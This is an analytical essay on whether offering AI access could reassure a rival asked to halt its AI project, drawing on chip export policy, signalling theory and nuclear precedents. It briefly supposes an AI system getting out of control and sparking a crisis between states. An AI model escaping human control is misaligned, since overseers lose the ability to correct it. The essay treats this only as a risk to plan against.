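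Civil and military uses are harder to separate for chips than for reactors. An inspector can check that a power plant produces electricity and that its spent fuel is still there, but a data center can run a hospital's software in the morning and train a forbidden model on the same machines at night. Inspections would have to cover what the chips were doing as well as where they were, which is why *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes chips that need permission before they switch from running models to training them.

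### Joint projects

States could also build advanced AI together, an idea often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund. A joint project might reduce members' fear of being left behind, since they would receive the results and have their own staff working on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions the idea but says it has attracted less interest from policymakers than a national project.

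*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a stricter version. One international laboratory would develop advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits and enforce a ban on such work everywhere else. The ban is not a threat to attack, but it needs some way to deal with a powerful state that refuses to join.

The same problem arose in 1946, when the United States presented the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would have run all dangerous nuclear work and shared the peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, so the Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, would have had to accept inspections while the United States was still armed.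 The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first and rejected the plan.

The table compares the AI proposals.

| Proposal | Benefit | Condition | Threat of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Unspecified share in a jointly supervised superintelligence | Better relations after a standoff | Yes, but separate from the benefit |
| Dennis and colleagues | Resources, access or income | Depends on the form and motive | None |
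| *Chips for Peace* | Benefits of safe advanced AI | Regulation at home | None; export controls instead |
| Trager and colleagues | Trade and access to chips | Certification of national oversight | None; trade restrictions instead |
| MAGIC | Benefits of a single laboratory | No advanced AI development elsewhere | None stated, though members enforce a ban |

The paper with the military threat therefore has the least developed offer, and the papers with developed offers rely on trade or goodwill. None of the papers works out a bargain in which a state threatens to sabotage a particular AI project and promises a particular benefit if the project stops.

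### Chips for China and the Gulf

The United States lets companies sell some AI chips to China but withholds better ones. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, which he called second-tier, was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

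China has ordered few of the chips. Bessent said this was because Chinese companies were trying to build their own, and that they were probably many years behind. He had an interest in describing China as behind, but the low orders are consistent with a government that would rather use worse chips than depend on a rival for better ones. Iran gave a similar reason for making its own reactor fuel. An offer of chips is worth less to such a government than their market price suggests.

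On November 16, three days before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to computing power. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes an interim final rule aimed at foreign data centers that rent out computing power. The rule covers centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and Russia (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). Exporters would also need licenses for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

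The Journal linked the timing to a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before. If that is right, China lost access partly because of American domestic politics, not because of anything its AI developers had just done. Iran had made a similar complaint about sanctions relief.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided both companies met security and reporting requirements. This is the closest existing practice to offering chip access to states that accept inspection. But the buyers were American partners, and Washington was trying to keep the chips from reaching China. It neither asked the Gulf states to give up an AI project nor threatened them.

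### Who controls access to models

A government that promised a rival access to American AI would be promising something owned by private companies, which have their own restrictions. OpenAI began blocking access to its developer service from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from its services, wherever they were based.

Washington could pay companies to serve a foreign government or change the law to require it. Without such steps, a promise to share AI's benefits could deliver less than expected, as sanctions relief for Iran did when European banks avoided doing business there.

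Companies could also give different customers different versions of a model. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this for dangerous biology, letting vetted laboratories use abilities that the public could not. A government could offer a rival's hospitals and universities access on similar terms while keeping to itself the models most useful for weapons or AI research. The rival would benefit, but it would not get the capability it most feared going without.

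### What Trump and Xi agreed about AI

The United States and China began discussing AI risks before the November summit. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Bessent said on November 10 that the two governments would share testing methods and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

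Such a channel could help with one problem in MAIM, the risk of mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American training run failed or an AI system got out of control, the two governments could find out the cause before either retaliated. Sharing testing methods would reveal much less than an inspection, since neither government would have to show the other what it was building.

Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen on November 19. Their joint declaration has four points, on United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear risks. It does not mention AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026).

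After discussing AI with Xi, Trump said they had agreed it was good to have guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He added that he meant guardrails "at a minimal level". Asked what that level was, he said they had not gone into definitions, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *Trump* (2026).

Bessent gave a more definite account the next day, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He variously said this covered "any military decisions" and only "major" military operations, which would exclude many decisions. Either version would apply to how armies use AI, but would not limit how powerful an AI system either country could build, and neither includes a promise to leave the other's data centers alone.

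Bessent also said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. He argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

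## Whether an offer of AI access would show limited aims

An offer of AI access is evidence of limited aims only if a coercer with wider aims would not make it. A government that meant to dominate its target could also promise free use of its AI models, if the promise kept the target from resisting for long enough. The target therefore has to work out what a lying government would lose by making the offer.

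### A test with invented numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a settlement is worth 50 to a coercer with limited aims and 30 to one with wider aims, which would use it only to lull the target until a better moment to attack. Suppose also that making the offer means giving up 40, none of which the coercer can take back. The coercer with limited aims would gain 10 overall, while the one with wider aims would lose 10 and so would make no offer. A target that receives an offer can therefore infer that the coercer's aims are limited.

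Suppose the offer is four years of access to AI models, at a cost of 10 a year. The coercer with limited aims still expects to pay 40. The other coercer plans to cut off access after the first year, so it expects to pay only 10. That leaves it with a net gain of 20, so it makes the same offer.

| Situation | Net gain with limited aims | Net gain with wider aims | What the target learns |
|---|---|---|---|
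| Cost of 40, none recoverable | 50 − 40 = 10 | 30 − 40 = −10 | The coercer has limited aims |
| Cost of 40, three quarters recoverable | 50 − 40 = 10 | 30 − 10 = 20 | Nothing |
| Cost of 40, none recoverable, lulling worth 500 | 50 − 40 = 10 | 500 − 40 = 460 | Nothing |

A more generous offer does not help in the second case. The deceiver bears only a quarter of the cost, so the offer would have to cost more than 120 to deter it, but a coercer with limited aims will not accept a cost above 50.

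In the third case, which AI might create, lulling the target gives the deceiver time to build an AI system that brings lasting dominance. The delay could then be worth 500 to the deceiver, and it would be willing to make any offer that an honest coercer would find worth making, so the target could not use the offer to tell them apart.

In principle, a coercer could get around this problem by agreeing to forfeit something worth more than 500 if it broke its promise. Yoder points out that a credible signal has to hurt a dishonest sender, but not necessarily an honest one. An honest coercer would expect to lose nothing under this arrangement, and a dishonest one that accepted the terms would no longer gain by breaking them. But it would be hard to find a penalty that would still hurt a state with lasting dominance.

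### Why a growing lead makes promises harder to believe

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) address a problem much like the third case. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every field and keep that position indefinitely. They are not sure such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared it enough might attack first. They think the United States could lower that risk by committing itself to restraint.

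The paper treats the United States as the state under threat. The same problem arises when the leading state makes the threat, because a rival that gives up its AI project also has to believe that the leader will not use its lead to destroy the rival.

Patell and Guest describe two reasons for the rival to doubt that an offer of AI access shows limited aims, the first of which they call the power shift problem. A state's behavior while others can still punish it is weak evidence of what it would do once they cannot. Penalties would also lose their force, since a sum that would hurt the United States now might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

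The type shift problem is that intentions change. New leaders take office, and leaders who sincerely wanted only a settlement may want more when dominance comes within reach. Iran had already experienced the simpler case, a change of leaders, when the sanctions relief that Obama agreed to lasted only 16 months after he left office.

In the paper's formal model, even a small chance of such a change can make an assurance fail. The rival compares the harm from attacking now with the harm from falling under the other state's control, multiplied by the chance that this happens. If war would do it 100 units of harm and domination 1,000, it attacks whenever it puts the chance of domination above 10 percent.

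### Four kinds of costly signal

Patell and Guest sort the signals a state could send into four kinds, following the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness for showing restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
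| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money it spends and cannot recover | An aggressive state will pay too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | An aggressive state will pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping its word | Assets left with a third party | The sum has to exceed the gains from dominance |

Most AI benefit sharing falls into the two middle rows. A gift of computing power is a sunk cost, and a promise of model access for ten years is a series of installments. Patell and Guest find that neither can show whether a state is aggressive or restrained. Both kinds of state want to avoid war, but the aggressive one also wants the dominance that peace would let it achieve, so it will give up at least as much to keep the peace.

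That result depends on how much the coercer gains by lulling the target. In the first case above, the gain was only 30, so an offer did separate the two coercers. A gain that small might fit a coercer that is already strong enough to attack whenever it likes and gains little by waiting, as the United States was with Libya in 2003. A coercer that expects its AI to make it far stronger in a few years has more to gain than that.

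The first and last rows are more promising, because the penalty falls only on a state that breaks its word. The penalty may not reveal whether a state is aggressive, but if it is large enough, even an aggressive state will keep its word. The usual penalty is political, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Yoder reaches a similar view from experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. A 2025 survey experiment that Patell and Guest cite found more encouraging evidence for the power of reputation. Allies might also object to a broken promise, but Yoder notes that their objections matter only if they could leave, and a country with overwhelming AI would leave its allies few alternatives.

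### Giving up the option to attack

A state could also try to make the attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. American developers might build AI systems without the abilities most useful for dominating another country, such as designing new weapons. Or they might build systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them for that purpose, even if the government orders it.

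Developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable. A rival would also have to check that the systems it knew about had these limits and that no secret systems lacked them. Even a system that kept to its limits could help invent a technology that the military later used against the rival, or help build a successor without the limits.

For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest weaker measures that a government could combine, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that tell AI models how to behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. They also sketch three mechanisms that they call speculative:

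- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
- **Active shields.** The United States would rely on weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would have to make up most of its arsenal, and nobody could be able to fool them about who had attacked.
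- **Automatic degradation.** Evidence of an American first strike would trigger the locking or destruction of important American assets. Patell and Guest compare this to snapback in the 2015 Iran deal, which also imposed its penalty unless somebody acted to stop it.

Escrow comes closest to the pledge in the invented example, but it too may be too small. Assets that seem enormous today may be worth little compared with lasting dominance, and a state with that much power might take them back by force. If the agreement returns the assets after a set time, an aggressive state can wait. Keeping chips abroad indefinitely would avoid this last problem, since the United States could still use them while they were there.

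Patell and Guest say the United States would be very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure it should.

### Reassuring a rival that is unsure

They argue more hopefully that these difficulties are worst when the rival is certain of the danger. A real government would not know whether AI can bring a decisive advantage, whether the United States would gain one first, or whether the United States would use it to destroy other states. The rival may therefore need only a little reassurance to hold back.

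In the compliance model from the beginning, the target complies when its expected reward plus 100(p − q) is more than 40, where p is the chance of attack if it defies the demand and q is the chance if it complies. Here q, the product of the three uncertainties, is the chance that a rival that stops its AI project will later fall victim to the leader's advantage. Suppose p is 0.8, there is no reward, and the leader does something that lowers the rival's estimate of the leader's hostility from 0.9 to 0.7.

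| Rival | An advantage is possible | The leader gets it | The leader would use it | q | 100(p − q) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, before | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | −10 | Refuses |
| Certain, after | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 10 | Refuses |
| Unsure, before | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 30 | Refuses |
| Unsure, after | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.39 | 41 | Complies |

The unsure rival complies even though it still thinks the leader is probably hostile. An offer that doesn't fully distinguish a leader with limited aims from a deceiver could therefore still be useful, as long as deceivers are somewhat less likely to make it. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the reassurance only has to last until then.

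The argument is sensitive to how bad the rival expects domination to be. In the table, the harm is 100, the same as for an ordinary attack. If the harm to the rival from losing its independence were 1,000, q would have to be below 0.04, and the unsure rival would comply only if it thought the chance that the leader was hostile was below about 7 percent. That may be too pessimistic, because a rival that refused to stop and then lost the race would face domination anyway. But a government that thinks its survival is at stake needs a lot of reassurance, even if it doubts that the danger is real.

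### Six things a coercer could offer

In their survey of benefit sharing, Dennis and colleagues briefly suggest that if the United States became extremely dominant in AI, it might share some benefits with competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They add that this would be riskier and politically harder than sharing with other countries.

The table compares six possible offers. The ratings are rough, and details such as the choice of model or chip could change them.

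| Offer | Speed of arrival | Can the coercer cut it off? | Help in rebuilding the forbidden project | Dependence on the coercer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model access | Days | Yes, at once | Some, since the models can write code and assist research | High |
| Computing time in the coercer's data centers | Days to weeks | Yes, at once | High, unless the coercer monitors its use | High |
| Chips | Months | Only future sales, unless the chips need regular authorization | High | Moderate, for software and newer chips |
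| Model weights | Hours, once approved | No | Very high for the best models | Low |
| A share of income | Quick after a possibly long political fight | Only future payments | Indirect, since money buys chips and engineers | Moderate |
| A seat in a joint project | Years | Yes, but the target's staff keep what they have learned | High | Moderate |

The value of any of these offers depends on what the target can get without a deal. Dennis and colleagues noted in early 2025 that most of the world could already use freely downloadable models nearly as good as the best ones. A target with good models of its own gains only what the offer adds to them.

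Unlike the other offers, a seat in a joint project would let the target's own engineers see what the leader was building. They could then learn about the leader's aims directly, without inferring them from how much it gave up. This works only if the leader has no second project elsewhere.

### How China's chip access changed

American policy on chip sales to China gives some idea of how reliable such offers have been. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Washington halted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December it approved the more powerful H200 for sale to China.

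These chips arrived slowly. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the official in charge of export controls told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first notable deliveries followed in August, when China was granting import licenses case by case. It adds that most of the chips Chinese companies could buy had to stay outside the mainland, and that Chinese-made chips already led the mainland market.

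On November 17, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Washington had not withdrawn its approval, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), but the offer had lasted less than a year.

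The United States did not make the H200 sales conditional on China giving up an AI project, so they are not evidence of whether offering chips can reassure China. But they show how hard it would be for China to interpret such an offer. Yoder argues that reassurance often fails because the receiver cannot tell which interest motivates a friendly act. Since Washington gets a share of the H200 revenue, China could reasonably see its approval of the sales as a way to make money.

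Hosted access has already proved easy to restrict. In The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026), the American official Jacob Helberg defended brief restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a way to protect infrastructure. That may have been a good reason, but a country whose hospitals relied on those models would still have lost access to them.

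The United States also attaches conditions to AI partnerships. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a draft American letter warned 35 countries in US-led AI groupings that they could not also join China's rival framework. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called this coercion in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026). The newspaper had a political interest in saying so, but Beijing may well look for a political demand behind an American offer of AI access too.

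### Access that is safe to give, or hard to take back

A coercer wants to be able to withdraw its offer if the target cheats, but the target wants an offer that the coercer cannot withdraw, because a coercer lying about its aims would lose little by making any other kind. Most of the offers in the table satisfy only one side. Hosted access suits the coercer, which can cut it off, while the weights of a leading model suit the target but would give it much of the capability that the coercer had threatened to destroy.

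Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, similarly distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Free use of a model is a benefit, while handing over the weights, or a veto over how the leading state uses its AI, would change the balance of power between the two states. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop its most advanced work, since the United States could go back on the deal and leave China with little in return.

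Some offers fall between these extremes:

- Money already paid is hard to recover. It could help to rebuild the project, but only after the target had bought chips and hired engineers.
- Finished products, such as the design of a new drug, are impossible to take back and of little use for AI research.
- Justen suggests models one to three generations old, or narrow ones built for a task such as health care. The coercer could give away their weights with less risk.
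- Defensive technology, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws, would make the target safer whatever the coercer's aims were.

The second and third kinds are weak evidence, because the coercer gives up little by providing them, so a deceiver would provide them too. A payment could be large enough to distinguish the two coercers if the prize were small. Defensive technology lowers the harm of a later attack without requiring the target to trust anyone. But if the coercer originally threatened to sabotage the target's data centers by cyberattack, better defenses would weaken that threat and protect a forbidden project along with everything else.

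Technical limits built into chips might ease the conflict. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges an AI agreement partly by how much a side could improve its chance of winning the race by breaking the agreement first. A coercer could give the target chips that run existing models but cannot train a dangerous new one. If the chips enforced that limit themselves and worked without further permission, the target could keep using them even if relations worsened. Patell and Guest report that the necessary technology may take several more years to develop.

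Small steps could also reduce the trust that each side needs. Justen suggests that China could pause its project without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. The interim Iran deal of 2013 worked this way. But stored centrifuges keep most of their value for years, while an AI project that stops for a year may fall far behind. The ability to restart would therefore protect China less than it protected Iran, especially if the United States continued its own project during the pause.

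### How far the nuclear comparisons hold

Iran's oil waivers are the closest match for chip licenses and hosted access. Officials can quickly withdraw any of these permissions, as the Treasury did with Iran's oil license after 16 days. Each also depends on private companies being willing to do the permitted business. Nvidia gave up sales that Washington still allowed, much as large banks avoided Iran in 2016.

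Computing time is reasonably comparable to the fuel oil supplied to North Korea, because both are delivered regularly and the supplier can stop the deliveries. North Korea's long plutonium freeze suggests that a revocable benefit can keep an agreement going, even if it doesn't remove the target's fear of attack.

Light-water reactors are a poorer match for AI access because, although they take years to build, a finished one would have kept producing the same amount of electricity for decades. A chip or model soon falls behind newer ones, so the target has to keep relying on the coercer for new deliveries. Because models age this quickly, a gift of older model weights is also less dangerous than it first appears.

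*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, along with the common objections to doing so. AI is useful throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon has one purpose. AI projects are harder to detect than nuclear ones, private companies do most of the work, and experts disagree more about the danger. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

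These differences make an inducement harder to police, because the same chips can deliver the benefit and train a forbidden model. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, found that strong verification had been vital to the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies. Both agencies also encourage countries to join by helping members use the technology peacefully. Members receive that help in return for accepting rules that apply to many countries, whereas an offer of AI access would come from one rival that is threatening another.

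The most important difference is that the coercer's lead may grow every month after a state stops its AI project, whereas the gap in power between Libya and the United States hardly changed after Libya shipped out its centrifuges. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. On the same account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other. An offer of AI access from a state that keeps extending its lead would look more like the Baruch Plan than the treaty.

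### The case for making the offer

An offer of AI access can be useful even if it does not prove that the coercer's aims are limited. As the earlier sabotage example showed, even a modest reward can tip a target toward stopping if the target expects to receive it and is not too afraid of what comes later. Few nuclear inducements could be delivered as quickly as hosted access. The target's scientists could be using the coercer's models within days and could confirm that they worked before the target shut anything down.

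The offer could also ease the target's fears somewhat. If the target doubts that AI will bring anyone lasting dominance, it will see less for the giver to gain by deceiving it, so a gift that requires sacrifice is stronger evidence of limited aims. The uncertain rival in the compliance model needed only a moderate change in its beliefs to comply.

Both governments may also fear that one of them will lose control of its own AI. A leading government that fears this has an honest reason to want fewer dangerous projects, and its rival may believe that reason more readily than a general promise of goodwill. The leading government's offer would be more convincing if it also slowed its own project.

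### The case against it

An offer of AI access is weakest as evidence of limited aims when the target is most afraid. A government that expects AI to decide whether it survives will assume that a coercer hiding larger aims would give up almost anything for a few years without resistance. It could then infer nothing about the coercer's aims from even a generous offer of free models and chips.

Access could even add to the target's fears. Dennis and colleagues warn that if a country comes to rely on foreign AI for its economy and public services, the supplier can threaten to cut it off unless it changes some other policy. The target would have given up its own project and given the coercer a second way to threaten it, without bombing or sabotage.

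Offering a state benefits for stopping its AI work may also encourage that work. As Justen points out, a state that expects benefits for slowing down has a reason to speed up first, to gain bargaining power.

The kinds of AI access a coercer is most likely to offer probably would not show that its aims are limited. Revocable access can reward a target for compliance, but the target would have to trust the government it already fears. Restrictions on the coercer's own AI would address that fear more directly. For example, if the coercer let the target's engineers into its most advanced AI project, it would have to hide any plans that contradicted its assurances from people working inside the project. But this would also expose secrets that could help the target catch up, so American security officials would probably refuse.
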